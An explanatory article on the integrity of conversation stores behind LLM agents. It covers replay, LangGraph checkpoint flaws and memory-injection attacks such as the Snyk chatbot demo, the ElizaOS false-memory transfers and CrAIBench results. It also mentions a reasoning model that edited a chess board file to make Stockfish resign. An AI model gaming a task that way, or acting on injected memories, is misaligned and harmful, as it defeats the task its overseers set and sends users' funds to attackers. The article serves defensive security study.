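# Memory integrity in language model conversation stores

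## What does it mean for a language model to replay a stored conversation?

A language model takes text as input and produces a continuation of it. It keeps nothing between requests. Chatbots and AI agents (models that can act through other software, for instance by sending a payment) still seem to remember what people told them last week because the applications built around the model save messages in a conversation store, which may be a log, a database or a search index, and later put the saved text back into the model's input as a record of the past. This last step is called replay. Memory integrity concerns whether the replayed text is what someone originally wrote, who wrote it, and whether anything has gone missing since.

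Suppose an accounts assistant pays suppliers for a small company. Its store holds one thread (a continuing conversation filed under an id) with four records. In record 1, the user gives the account number of a supplier called Halden as 4471, and in record 2 the assistant confirms it. In record 3, the user allows the assistant to pay Halden up to 500 without asking, and in record 4 the assistant confirms that. A week later, Halden sends an invoice for 320 and the user asks the assistant to deal with it. The model can get the account number and the permission only from those four records.

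### A call without memory

Developers' software sends requests to a commercial model through an API. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this interface as stateless by default, meaning the application sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also calls each text request "independent and stateless". To handle the Halden invoice, the application loads the four records, adds the user's new message and sends all five. With the user's next message, it sends those five again, along with the assistant's reply.

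Anthropic and OpenAI will also keep the history on their own servers if a developer prefers. Anthropic's version is a beta feature whose threads expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI offers a longer-lived conversation object, and also lets a developer refer to the previous response instead of resending it. In either company's system, the model still needs the earlier text as input. When a developer sends only a reference to the previous response, OpenAI still bills every earlier message in the chain as input each time.

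Every message in the list has a role. A system message holds the operator's instructions, a user message holds what the person typed, an assistant message holds what the model supposedly answered, and a tool message holds the output of another program. Software turns the list into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. In harmony, the prompt format OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, a special token opens each message, the role name follows, a second special token introduces the content, and a third closes the message. When instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer messages, user messages, and finally assistant and tool messages. The role therefore determines a message's authority, but it is only a label added by whichever program assembled the sequence.

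OpenAI's worked example of a second turn also shows that even a replay without tampering differs from what the model originally generated. The application includes the earlier answer but drops the reasoning that led to it, and replaces the token that ended generation with the ordinary end-of-message token.

A replay does not have to match anything that happened. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers may write them themselves. OpenAI illustrates its interface with a knock-knock joke in which the developer has supplied the assistant's line. This is useful, but it means that the interface does not distinguish a reply the model gave from an invented one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), an early study of tampering with chat history, attributes the problem to the way history from the server and new input from the user are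 merged into one sequence, with no firm boundary between them in the model's architecture.

### Does the model notice?

A language model receives a stored conversation only as text, so it is usually said to treat earlier assistant messages as its own words. That is roughly right, but recent experiments show that some chat models process their own messages differently from another model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many. Five chat models each had lower entropy while processing their own answers than while processing another model's answers to the same questions. The gap was almost absent in the smallest models and grew with size. It did not appear in the one base model tested, which had not yet been trained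 to act as an assistant.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some recent models can identify replaced assistant messages better than chance when asked, but that models told simply to continue almost never mention the replacement. The accounts assistant is in the second situation because nobody asks it whether record 2 is genuine. An edit that changes four digits also leaves very little to notice.

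The content of a model's earlier replies affects its later ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed completed conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shortening the history does not seem to explain the effect, because on a smaller controlled set, short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and replacements padded to the original length raised them by 0.068. The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most of these single replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result.

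Those replacements were bland, but a hostile one can aim for a particular result. In Snyk's *How chat memory manipulation can ruin your AI system*, a demonstration by a security vendor, a car-rental chatbot first refuses to cancel a booking because the terms forbid it. The attacker then uses a flaw in the site's search box to write six rows into the chat database. In these rows, the assistant grants the customer a permanent exemption from the terms and reports the booking as cancelled, although it has not been. When the customer next asks for confirmation, the model calls the function that deletes the booking. This is a single staged case with no reported success rate, but the attack needed only an ordinary database flaw.

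*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) identifies eight chatbot plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, that receive the whole conversation history from the visitor's browser with each message and don't check it. A visitor can therefore rewrite the assistant's past replies. In seven of the eight, the visitor can also add system messages, which the model treats as further instructions from the operator, and the administrators' dashboards don't show that this has happened.

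### Logs, checkpoints and long-term memory

The simplest store is the full message log. OpenAI's *Sessions* documents one in the company's toolkit for building agents: before each run the software fetches the thread's history and puts it in front of the new input, and after the run it saves whatever is new, including tool calls. Record 1 of the Halden thread would look like this:

`{"role": "user", "content": "Halden's account number is 4471."}`

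The role is the only indication of who wrote it.

A checkpoint saves the state of the whole agent at one moment, so that a run can resume after a crash or wait for a person's approval. The messages are part of that state, along with the program's other variables and the step due to run next. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, takes such a snapshot after every step, as LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains, and files the snapshots in database tables under the thread's id. Each one points back to its predecessor. Trimmed to a few fields, with the four messages abbreviated, the latest Halden snapshot might read:

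`{"thread_id": "halden", "checkpoint_id": "c4", "parent": "c3", "values": {"messages": [1, 2, 3, 4]}, "next": []}`

Long-term memory works across threads. LangChain's *Persistence* separates it from checkpoints on exactly that ground, as the place for preferences and facts that should outlive a conversation, and OpenAI's *Enabling Long-Term Agent Memory with Oracle AI Agent Memory* (2026) draws a similar line between session history and durable findings. The entries are often not messages at all but notes that the application has distilled from them. One such note, in the layout that LangChain's *Stores* gives, would be:

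`{"value": {"memory": "May pay Halden up to 500 without asking"}, "key": "07e0", "namespace": ["user-17", "memories"], "created_at": "2026-11-02", "updated_at": "2026-11-02"}`

None of these fields names the writer, unless the developer puts a name inside the value.

An application can recall such notes by meaning instead of by id. A separate model turns each note and the user's latest message into embeddings, which are lists of numbers (1,536 of them in LangChain's example) that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The store then ranks the notes by their cosine similarity to the message. For two embeddings *a* and *b* this is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The application pastes the top few notes, three in LangChain's example, into the model's input. Replaying a log restores everything in order, whereas this kind of recall returns a few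 notes without the conversation around them. It might well return the note about the 500 limit but not the one with the account number.

### What can go wrong in a store

Six faults cover most of what can happen to the Halden thread.

| Fault | What happens | In the Halden thread | Breaks integrity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited record | Someone changes the content of an existing record | Records 1 and 2 now give the account as 9035 | Yes |
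| Inserted record | A record appears that no participant wrote | A new "user" message raises the limit to 5,000 | Yes |
| Deleted or reordered record | A genuine record disappears or changes place | Record 3 disappears, and record 4 confirms a permission that is no longer there | Yes |
| Record moved from another thread | A genuine record turns up where it does not belong | "Pay them up to 20,000 without asking", written about a different supplier, lands after record 4 | Yes |
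| Rollback | An older version of the store, once genuine, replaces the current one | Halden changes banks and the user updates the number; someone restores the four-record version, and payments go to the old account | Yes |
| False from the start | The store returns exactly what it received, but the content was never true | The user copied 4471 from a forged invoice | No |

According to one definition collected by NIST, the US standards agency, data has integrity if it has changed only in a specified and authorised manner. Authorisation matters because the same operation can be legitimate or malicious. OpenAI gives developers a function that removes the latest item from a session, so that a user can correct a question. LangChain lets developers return to an earlier checkpoint and run the agent again from there. A malicious deletion or rollback may leave the store in the same state as these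 features would, and the remaining records don't show who made the change.

Checking records one at a time is not enough either. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for internet engineers, distinguishes the integrity of a single packet from that of a stream, which also needs protection against insertion, reordering and deletion. The same distinction applies to conversations. A message moved from another thread is one that a user really wrote, but it doesn't belong in the thread where it now appears. After a rollback, each record is genuine and in its proper order, but the thread is out of date.

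### Who can check, and who can forge

Cryptography has four basic tools for detecting such changes, and they differ mainly in who holds a key.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible. It uses no key, so anyone can check a record against its hash or compute a new hash for a forged record. Snyk suggests storing a hashed fingerprint of the conversation as a defence. This works only if the fingerprint is stored somewhere the attacker cannot write. If it were in the same database as the messages, the search-box flaw in Snyk's demonstration could let the attacker replace both.

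A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), computed from a secret key *k* and a message *m*. Anyone who holds *k* can compute tags, and so can both check and forge them. If the accounts application and the company hosting its database both had the key, a valid tag on record 3 would not show which of them had written the record.

A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot use that key to produce another. A signature can therefore convince an outsider, such as an auditor, as long as the private key has stayed private.

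Authenticated encryption hides a message and makes any change to the encrypted text detectable. It usually uses a single secret key, and only someone who holds that key can read messages, check them for changes, or forge them.

These tools detect changes but do not prevent them. Shirey writes that integrity services in general can report a change but cannot prevent one unless the system is free of errors and no malicious user has access. Someone with write access to the Halden thread could still wipe it.

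Secrecy is separate from integrity. A plain-text log with a signature on every record has no confidentiality, but the signatures reveal any edit to a record. Encryption without authentication can keep records secret yet fail to reveal changes. Shirey describes a cut-and-paste attack, in which an attacker replaces pieces of the encrypted text with other encrypted pieces, so that the result appears to decrypt correctly but produces a forged message.

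Truth is also a separate matter, which is why the table has a "No". Shirey uses "data integrity" for the constancy of stored values, and has different names for whether the information is correct and whether its source deserves trust. If the user copied 4471 from a forged invoice, a valid signature on record 1 would show that the user wrote that number and that nobody has altered it since, but the 320 would still go to the forger.

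## How are conversation logs saved and reloaded, and what follows when the saved copy is altered?

LangGraph's code and table layouts are public, so we can trace a saved thread from when an application writes it to when a model reads it again. Suppose the accounts assistant runs on LangGraph and keeps its checkpoints in SQLite, which stores a database as a single file on the application's own disk. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, suggests SQLite for development and PostgreSQL, a full database server, for production.

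### Writing the Halden thread

LangGraph saves and loads its snapshots through a component called a checkpointer. To save one, the checkpointer serialises the agent's state, which means that it turns the messages and other Python objects into a string of bytes, and inserts a row into a table named `checkpoints`. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, an analysis for the security firm Check Point, gives the table's seven columns. The latest Halden row might fill them like this:

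`{"thread_id": "halden", "checkpoint_ns": "", "checkpoint_id": "c4", "parent_checkpoint_id": "c3", "type": "msgpack", "checkpoint": (bytes), "metadata": {"source": "loop", "step": 2}}`

The first three columns locate the row. The namespace, `checkpoint_ns`, is empty because the snapshot belongs to the main agent, not to a smaller one running inside it. The fourth column points to the previous snapshot, `type` names the encoding of the bytes in `checkpoint`, and `metadata` records how the snapshot came about.

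The database checks very little at this stage. It allows only one row for each combination of thread, namespace and checkpoint id. The application supplies the parent's id, and the table definition doesn't require a row with that id to exist. No column holds a hash, a MAC, a signature or the name of whoever wrote the row.

The encoding, msgpack, is a compact binary format similar to JSON. It can represent text, numbers, lists and dictionaries, but an agent's state also contains Python objects such as messages and dates. LangGraph stores these using msgpack's extension mechanism. In one common form, the stored bytes contain the name of a Python module, the name of something inside that module, and an argument to pass to it. For an exact amount such as 320.00, they would name Python's class for decimal numbers and give the text "320.00" as the argument. So a checkpoint contains both data and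 the names of code to run when LangGraph loads it.

LangGraph's official method for editing a thread adds a new checkpoint with the changed values and leaves the old one in place. It sets the new row's `source` to "update", so a reviewer can search for such edits. LangChain explains that the developer can also choose which step of the agent the edit is attributed to. A correction typed by a person can therefore be recorded as coming from the model's step. Someone who edits the table directly can put anything in the metadata, including `source`.

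Some stores keep no earlier version of a conversation to compare with the current one. LangGraph's "shallow" PostgreSQL saver replaces a thread's stored checkpoint at every save, as the query in LangChain's *UPSERT_CHECKPOINTS_SQL* shows. The JavaScript message store described in TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)* also overwrites the whole transcript each time. If an application loads an altered transcript, adds a message and saves it, the store keeps only the altered version.

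### Loading it back

When the Halden invoice arrives, the application asks LangGraph to continue the thread `halden`. Unless the application names a particular checkpoint, the checkpointer looks through the rows with that thread id and namespace and takes the one with the highest checkpoint id. This is normally the newest snapshot, because checkpoint ids increase over time. The query cannot verify that the application wrote that row, or that it never wrote a newer one. If someone deletes c4, the thread resumes from c3 without an error, and if someone adds a row with a higher id, the thread resumes from that row.

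By default, every checkpoint contains the full list of messages, so the older Halden rows also hold the account number. Comparing the rows would expose an edit made only to c4. The loading routine in LangChain's guide to building checkpointers does not compare them. It fetches one checkpoint row and any rows linked to it in a second table, which holds the output of individual steps. If one of several parallel steps fails, LangGraph reuses the saved output of the steps that succeeded instead of rerunning them. A forged row in the second table could therefore supply the result of a step that never ran.

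A newer storage option, still in beta, saves only what changed at each checkpoint, because repeating a long message list every time wastes space. LangGraph rebuilds the list by following each checkpoint back to its parent, so the thread depends on its older rows. LangChain warns developers that if the lookup of a parent finds nothing, the rebuild stops and the list comes back empty, with no error. The warning concerns faulty checkpointers, but deleting the parent row would make the same lookup fail. The accounts assistant would then receive no account number or permission, and no sign that either had existed.

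A gap in the history can appear without tampering. LangGraph can save each checkpoint before the next step begins, while the next step runs, or only when the whole run ends. The second setting carries a small risk of losing a checkpoint in a crash, and the third saves no intermediate state. A checker that detected a missing row would therefore need another way to tell an attack from a crash.

Next, the checkpointer reads the row's `type` to choose a decoder. Porat lists the possible values: three for empty or raw data, plus JSON, msgpack, and pickle, a Python format that LangGraph disables by default. An unknown value causes an error. But the value is stored in the same row as the bytes, so anyone who can replace the bytes can also choose their decoder. The decoder fails on malformed bytes, but nothing else checks the snapshot's contents before the messages go into the model's input.

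LangGraph does have an optional encrypted serialiser, which is off unless the developer supplies a key.

### The default accepts any Python type

Because the stored bytes can determine which code runs on loading, much of the risk depends on which types the serialiser allows. LangChain's *langgraph.checkpoint*, the current reference for the package, warns that the serialiser by default allows any Python type it finds in checkpoint data. It advises new applications to switch on strict mode or supply a list of permitted types. The release of 14 November 2026 still had this default, and its documentation, LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), repeats the warning word for word.

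By default, the serialiser logs a warning when it meets a type that the developer has not registered, then rebuilds the object anyway, according to LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*. In *How to register type in langgraph*, a post on LangChain's forum, the developer sog quoted the warning that the type "will be blocked in a future version". Sog was using version 4.0.1 of the checkpoint package, and version 4.3.2 still did not block unregistered types by default.

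In strict mode, the serialiser rebuilds only a built-in set of harmless types, such as dates, decimals and file paths, and the types that LangGraph infers from the agent's declared state. Some checkpointers do not support this inference, and a custom decoding function can bypass the restriction.

Strict mode can also break programs. In *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, a developer connecting UiPath's automation software to LangGraph objected that registering a few of the company's own types puts the whole serialiser into strict mode. Any unregistered type, including those belonging to the company's customers, then loads as a plain dictionary instead of the object the program expects.

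Like LangGraph, the agent framework Apache Burr has a decoder that takes the module name from the stored data, according to its documentation, *Serialization & Deserialization*. Burr accepts a list of permitted modules to protect against a compromised store, but the developer has to supply it, as in LangGraph.

### Transcripts and memory files on disk

Coding agents, which edit and run software on a developer's machine, commonly keep their transcripts and memory notes there as ordinary files. These files are protected mainly by the operating system's file permissions, which usually let any program running under the same user account change them. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, list log files among the stores an attacker could rewrite. They also say that agents often keep their memory on the user's side or with a third party, where it is open to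 tampering.

The agent itself may have write access. Patlan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reasoning model playing chess against the program Stockfish edited the file that held the board position. The edit made Stockfish's position look lost, and Stockfish resigned.

Reading a plain text file does not rebuild any Python objects, which is one advantage over a LangGraph checkpoint. But changing the Halden account number in the file takes only a text editor.

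Files can also hold LangGraph checkpoints. In DataRobot's *dr fs checkpointer*, a file's path includes the thread id, the namespace and the checkpoint id, and some file names contain SHA-256 hashes. These hashes are computed from labels, such as a task's id or the name and version of a piece of state, and not from the file's contents, so someone could rewrite the contents and the name would still match.

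### Three flaws in LangGraph's checkpointers

On 11 June 2026, Porat described three vulnerabilities in this machinery, all of which Check Point had reported to LangChain on 19 November 2025. Two of them together allowed an outsider to run code on the server hosting the agent. Only a small share of LangGraph's users can have been exposed, although it has more than 50 million downloads a month. An application was at risk if its developers hosted it themselves, used the checkpointer for SQLite or Redis (another database), and let users control the filter for searching a thread's history.

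The managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was unaffected because, according to Porat, it runs on PostgreSQL. LangGraph's maintainers add in *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, that customers of the service cannot install their own checkpointer. LangChain's reference describes the basic SQLite checkpointer as meant for demos and small projects, which should have kept it out of most large systems.

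The first flaw, CVE-2025-67644, is an SQL injection. If a program pastes a user's text into a database query written in the language SQL, the user can add instructions of their own. A filter on LangGraph's history has a key, such as "user_id", and a value, such as "alice". LangGraph passed the values to the database separately, as data, but pasted the keys into the query without checking that they were plain field names.

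A user who supplied a malicious key could retrieve every checkpoint in the table, not only those that matched the filter. Porat found that the user could also add a made-up row to the results. This row never has to exist in the database, so stricter control over who may write to the table would not have prevented this. The checkpointer could not tell a row it had saved from one made up in the query.

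The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, was in how the checkpointer decoded that row. The decoder imported any module named in the bytes and called any function named from that module, using the argument supplied in the bytes. It did not check that the result would be something that belongs in a conversation, such as a message or a date. An attacker who controlled the bytes could therefore run commands on the server. To exploit the full chain of flaws, an attacker only had to request a thread's history with a crafted filter.

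LangGraph's maintainers published an advisory on this flaw, GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), in March 2026. They treat the flaw as a way to worsen an existing break-in, because the attacker must first be able to alter stored checkpoints, and they report no evidence that anyone had exploited it. They had already fixed the first flaw, which had made write access unnecessary for an attacker in some applications.

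Records disagree about the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) notes that no patch is public, while Porat's timeline lists version 4.0.1 of the checkpoint package as the fix. The maintainers' advisory, which is the one to follow, lists version 1.0.10 of LangGraph itself. Upgrading alone is not enough, because the advisory's remedy is strict mode, which the developer still has to switch on. LangChain's current reference still warns that an attacker who can write to the checkpoint database may be able to trigger code execution.

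This flaw's severity is usually scored 6.8 out of 10 (medium), but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) lists it as 7.2 (high). The higher score is for an attacker who can strike from anywhere on the internet, and the lower one is for an attacker who must be on a neighbouring network.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, is the same kind of injection in the Redis checkpointer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) places it in the JavaScript version of the package, which put both the keys and the values of a filter into the query without escaping, the step that marks special characters as ordinary text. An attacker could use this to bypass the access controls the filter was supposed to enforce. OSV's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) scores the flaw only for loss of confidentiality, which in the Halden thread would mean that someone could read the account number but not change it.

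Check Point also found places in both the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers where the code put numbers, such as a limit on results, directly into the query. Python does not enforce declared types when a program runs, so a caller could have passed text instead of a number. LangChain fixed these places as a precaution. Other researchers independently found the first two flaws during the same months.

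### The same fault in the JSON decoder

LangGraph's JSON decoder has had the same problem twice. The first case, CVE-2025-64439, became public shortly before Check Point's report. LangGraph normally saved state as msgpack, but fell back to JSON when certain invalid Unicode characters in the state made the msgpack encoder fail. The JSON decoder could then rebuild arbitrary objects and call functions. According to the maintainers in OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), an attacker needed no access to the database. The application only had to save hostile input from a user, since the invalid characters would trigger the fallback to JSON and the rest of the input would specify what the decoder would run. The fix restricted which classes the JSON decoder could rebuild and stopped LangGraph from saving in that format.

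LangGraph could still read JSON, however, and an attacker with write access to the table can choose the decoder by changing the `type` column. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) recorded that the JSON decoder could lead to code execution, five days after Porat wrote in his June 2026 article that it did not. A researcher at the security company CyStack had found that the decoder would still rebuild objects an application did not expect. According to the maintainers' text in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), LangGraph's own encoder had not relied on this behaviour since the move to msgpack. The decoder had kept accepting records that LangGraph no longer produced. As before, the maintainers judged that an attacker would first need write access, and they knew of no real attacks that used the flaw.

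| Vulnerability | Published | Severity | What the attacker needs | Missing check | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | 5 November 2025 | 7.4, high | An application that saves hostile input | Which objects JSON may rebuild | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | 10 December 2025 | 7.3, high | Control over filter keys | Whether a key is only a field name | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
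| CVE-2026-27022 | 18 February 2026 | 6.5, medium | Control over filter keys or values | Whether filter text contains query syntax | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 (JavaScript) |
| CVE-2026-28277 | 5 March 2026 | 6.8, medium | Control over stored bytes | Which objects msgpack may rebuild | langgraph 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
| CVE-2026-48775 | 16 June 2026 | 6.8, medium | Write access to stored checkpoints | Which objects JSON may rebuild | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

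The score in the first row uses version 4 of the rating scale and the others use version 3, so the decimals are not strictly comparable.

### Changing 4471 to 9920

Each fix in the table keeps out hostile queries or code. Suppose the developer of the accounts assistant has installed them all and switched on strict mode. Someone then gets write access to the SQLite file, opens row c4, and changes 4471 to 9920 in both the user's message and the assistant's confirmation. Both numbers have four digits, so the length of the stored data doesn't change.

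The user asks the assistant to deal with the Halden invoice. The checkpointer finds the row with the highest checkpoint id under the right thread id. Its `type` is still msgpack, and the bytes decode without error. They contain only text and messages, which strict mode allows because its permitted types include LangChain's common message classes. An agent needs to load messages to resume a conversation. The model receives a history in which the user gave Halden's account number as 9920 and the assistant confirmed it. The assistant sends the money to 9920 because the invoice for 320 is below the limit of 500.

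The server has run only the developer's code. Strict mode restricts what kind of object a record may contain, and 9920 and 4471 are the same kind.

Code execution is more serious than a false message. An attacker who can run commands on the server may find passwords and cloud credentials there, and can also rewrite the conversation. A false message lets the attacker do only what the agent can do, but it does not depend on a programming error in the decoder, so patching the decoder does not prevent it. It also leaves a history that looks normal to anyone who reads it later, in which the user gave a number, the assistant confirmed it, and the payment went to that number.

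### False memories in ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tested the second harm on agents built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At the time, ElizaOS agents managed over $25 million in total. ElizaOS keeps its whole conversation history, across users and platforms, in one external database, and regularly puts parts of it into the model's input.

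The researchers describe everything an agent has in front of it at time *t* as a context with four parts:

*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the user's prompt, *d*ₜ is data from outside such as web pages, *k* is fixed knowledge, and *h*ₜ is the stored history. In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker adds hostile text δ to the prompt or to the outside data. In memory injection, the attacker adds it to the history, so the agent acts on (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ ⊕ δ), where ⊕ means inserting the text. The attack succeeds if the altered context makes the agent likely to take an action the attacker chose and the user did not want.

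The researchers began with ordinary prompt injection. A reply on the social network X asked an ElizaOS agent to send a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether to "my other account", and the agent did so, first on a test network and then with real money. The researchers then marked such replies as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in them, which stopped the attack. The defence failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. The history then contained a similar completed transaction, and the agent treated the attacker's request as another of the same kind.

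For direct memory injection, the researchers added a false user message to the agent's database with an instruction to send all future transfers to the attacker's address. They then requested a valid transfer to a named recipient on a test network, and the agent sent the funds to the attacker. Neither the request nor any outside data contained anything hostile at that point. This resembles the Halden edit, except that the false record was an instruction rather than a false fact.

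The attack also worked without direct access to the database. On the chat platform Discord, an attacker sent a message containing invented history in the format of ElizaOS's own memory, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the entire message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent loaded the invented history and paid the attacker. Like the number from the forged invoice, this record was already false when it was saved, so it would have passed an integrity check.

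These demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible. To measure how often they work, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark of simulated blockchain tasks such as trading and voting. Its main part pairs 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks. They gave each agent the same hostile instructions in two ways. For prompt injection, they put the instructions in outside data, inside a persuasive message that addressed the model by name and carried the user's signature. For memory injection, they presented the instructions as a summary of past actions, with only a neutral introduction.

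They tested four models under three system prompts: a default, one that warned about risky content in memory and tool output, and one that required the user's confirmation before any transaction. These are the results for the 78 trading tasks, with 390 attacks, under the default and confirmation prompts.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack: default, confirmation | Prompt injection succeeds: default, confirmation | Memory injection succeeds: default, confirmation |
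|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68, 2 | 58.5%, 11.3% | 94.6%, 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68, 11 | 75.1%, 4.1% | 96.2%, 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53, 18 | 75.1%, 10.8% | 78.7%, 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74, 61 | 0.8%, 0.2% | 73.9%, 35.9% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never followed hostile instructions in outside data, but it followed those in its supposed memory 55.1% of the time across all tasks and prompts. With GPT-4o, the confirmation prompt more than halved the success rate of memory injection on the trading tasks, but it also cut the number of tasks the agent completed without any attack from 68 to 11. Part of the apparent protection therefore came from the agent completing fewer tasks of any kind. Memory injection still succeeded in 59.7% to 88.7% of cases under the same prompt on the voting and digital-collectible tasks, where the false memories were the most manipulative.

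The benchmark places the false memory directly into the model's input. The percentages therefore measure what happens after an attacker has altered the store and the agent has retrieved the altered entry, not how hard either step is. All four models are long out of date, so the figures are poor estimates for current agents. The difference between the two kinds of attack is more informative, because both used the same core instructions and the memory version presented them more plainly.

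A smaller test suggests that the problem extends beyond cryptocurrency. In nine tasks, the researchers tried to make Browser-Use, an agent that navigates websites, send a user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. Prompt injections and false history entries each succeeded more than 80% of the time against the undefended agent. Security instructions and markers around retrieved content stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single false entry in the history still worked in many cases.

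Training protected against memory injection much better than prompting did. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 harmless ones. On 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks, the success rate of memory injection fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The share of attacked tasks in which the model did what the user wanted rose from 44.6% to 85.1%. However, the training and test attacks were similar, and the tasks were simple.

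Such training also seems unlikely to help with the Halden thread. In the benchmark, the user's request conflicts with the false memory, so a model can learn to prefer the request. In the Halden thread, the user only asks the accounts assistant to deal with an invoice. That request does not conflict with 9920, and the assistant has no other source for the account number.

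## Why do these stores not check what they return?

A MAC computed when the application saved the Halden thread would have exposed the change from 4471 to 9920, unless whoever made the change also had the key. LangGraph's default setup includes no such check. Developers rarely explain why a check is missing, but LangGraph's maintainers come close to explaining it in their security advisories.

### The database counts as trusted

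The maintainers treat the checkpoint database as part of the trusted system. In their description of the msgpack flaw, reproduced in GitLab's advisory database, they write that in most deployments write access to the stored checkpoints "already implies a serious incident". This assumption also lowers the flaw's severity score. The entry lists the privileges an attacker needs as high, which gives a score of 6.8 out of 10. With the other ratings unchanged, the score would be 8.0 if an attacker needed only low privileges and 8.8 if they needed none.

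This argument is strong because someone who can write to the Halden database can usually also read every conversation in it, delete them all, and change other tables, perhaps including the one that lists what each user may do. Business software doesn't usually put a MAC on every invoice or account balance either. It relies on passwords, permissions and network rules to keep intruders out. If an intruder came in through the application's server, the key is probably on that server too, so the intruder can compute a valid tag for 9920 and the check passes.

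The argument fails when someone can write to the store, or fake its results, without controlling the application, as injection flaws allow. In Snyk's demonstration the attacker wrote to the chat table through a search box, and in the Check Point case the forged row never entered the database. Neither attack would have revealed a key held outside the database. If LangGraph had checked a tag before decoding, it would have rejected the forged row instead of running the attacker's command.

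Other programs may also have write access. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, part of Amazon Web Services' Agentic AI Lens design guide, lists two common mistakes: sharing memory across agents by default, and letting every agent read and write the whole store. If the accounts assistant shared a store with an agent that writes newsletters, an attacker who took over the newsletter agent could rewrite the Halden thread. An attacker could do the same through a reporting tool with more access than it needs. A MAC would reveal these edits as long as the other programs do not have the accounts application's key.

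Backups are harder to handle because restoring last month's copy after a disk failure is a rollback, even if nobody means harm, and the old tags would still be valid. To detect the rollback, the application would also need to know which version is the latest.

The comparison with ordinary business software also fails. In a conventional payment system, editing a customer's notes does not change who may spend money, because separate code looks up permissions in a separate table. In the Halden thread, the permission is a sentence in a message, so someone with write access to the message table can gain control over payments by editing a message. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, an AI security researcher at Cisco, describes agent memory as a layer of instructions as well as stored information. His example is MemoryTrap, a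 since-fixed method of getting an attacker's content into the persistent memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Changing the history is a feature

Applications alter conversations all the time. They drop old messages to fit the model's input limit, replace long stretches with summaries, let users edit a question, and start new branches from earlier checkpoints. Suppose the accounts application computed one tag over the whole thread,

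*t* = MAC(*k*, *r*₁ ‖ *r*₂ ‖ *r*₃ ‖ *r*₄)

where ‖ means joining the records end to end. If the application later drops records 1 and 2 to save space, the tag no longer matches. It doesn't match a summary such as "Halden: account 4471, limit 500" either. If the user goes back to record 2 and continues differently from there, the thread has two legitimate histories, and the old tag fits only one of them. Developers would soon switch off a check that raised an alarm each time.

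That is a good reason not to rely on a single tag over a fixed transcript, but a weaker reason not to check at all. The application makes these changes itself, in code its developers control, so it can compute a new tag whenever it saves a new version, while someone who edits the SQLite file directly cannot.

AWS makes the same distinction for its own memory service, AgentCore Memory. When the service merges memories, it marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, which keeps a history of its own changes. AWS acknowledges that this history does not show whether someone altered a record outside the normal process, and it suggests adding MACs to detect such changes.

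No tag can detect that a summary has left out something important. *Trust No History*, a talk by Kaharova and Komenda at a 2026 conference of the security non-profit OWASP, describes an invented bank assistant that compresses a 90-minute conversation into 200 tokens. The rule that amounts above $50,000 need approval from the compliance department comes up once in the conversation, while the claim that fast-tracking is standard for important clients comes up several times. The summary keeps only the claim about fast-tracking. A MAC on this summary would still be valid, because the application did produce it.

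### Who would hold the key

Four parties could hold the key that protects the Halden thread, and a valid tag would mean something different in each case.

| Key holder | What a valid tag would show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | The user wrote this message | Users need a key on each device and a way to replace a lost one |
| Application | The application saved this record | The company running the application can still rewrite what the user said |
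| Framework | Little more than the application's own tag | LangGraph runs inside the application and has no separate place to keep a key |
| Model provider | The model produced this reply | The provider cannot confirm that the user's messages are genuine |

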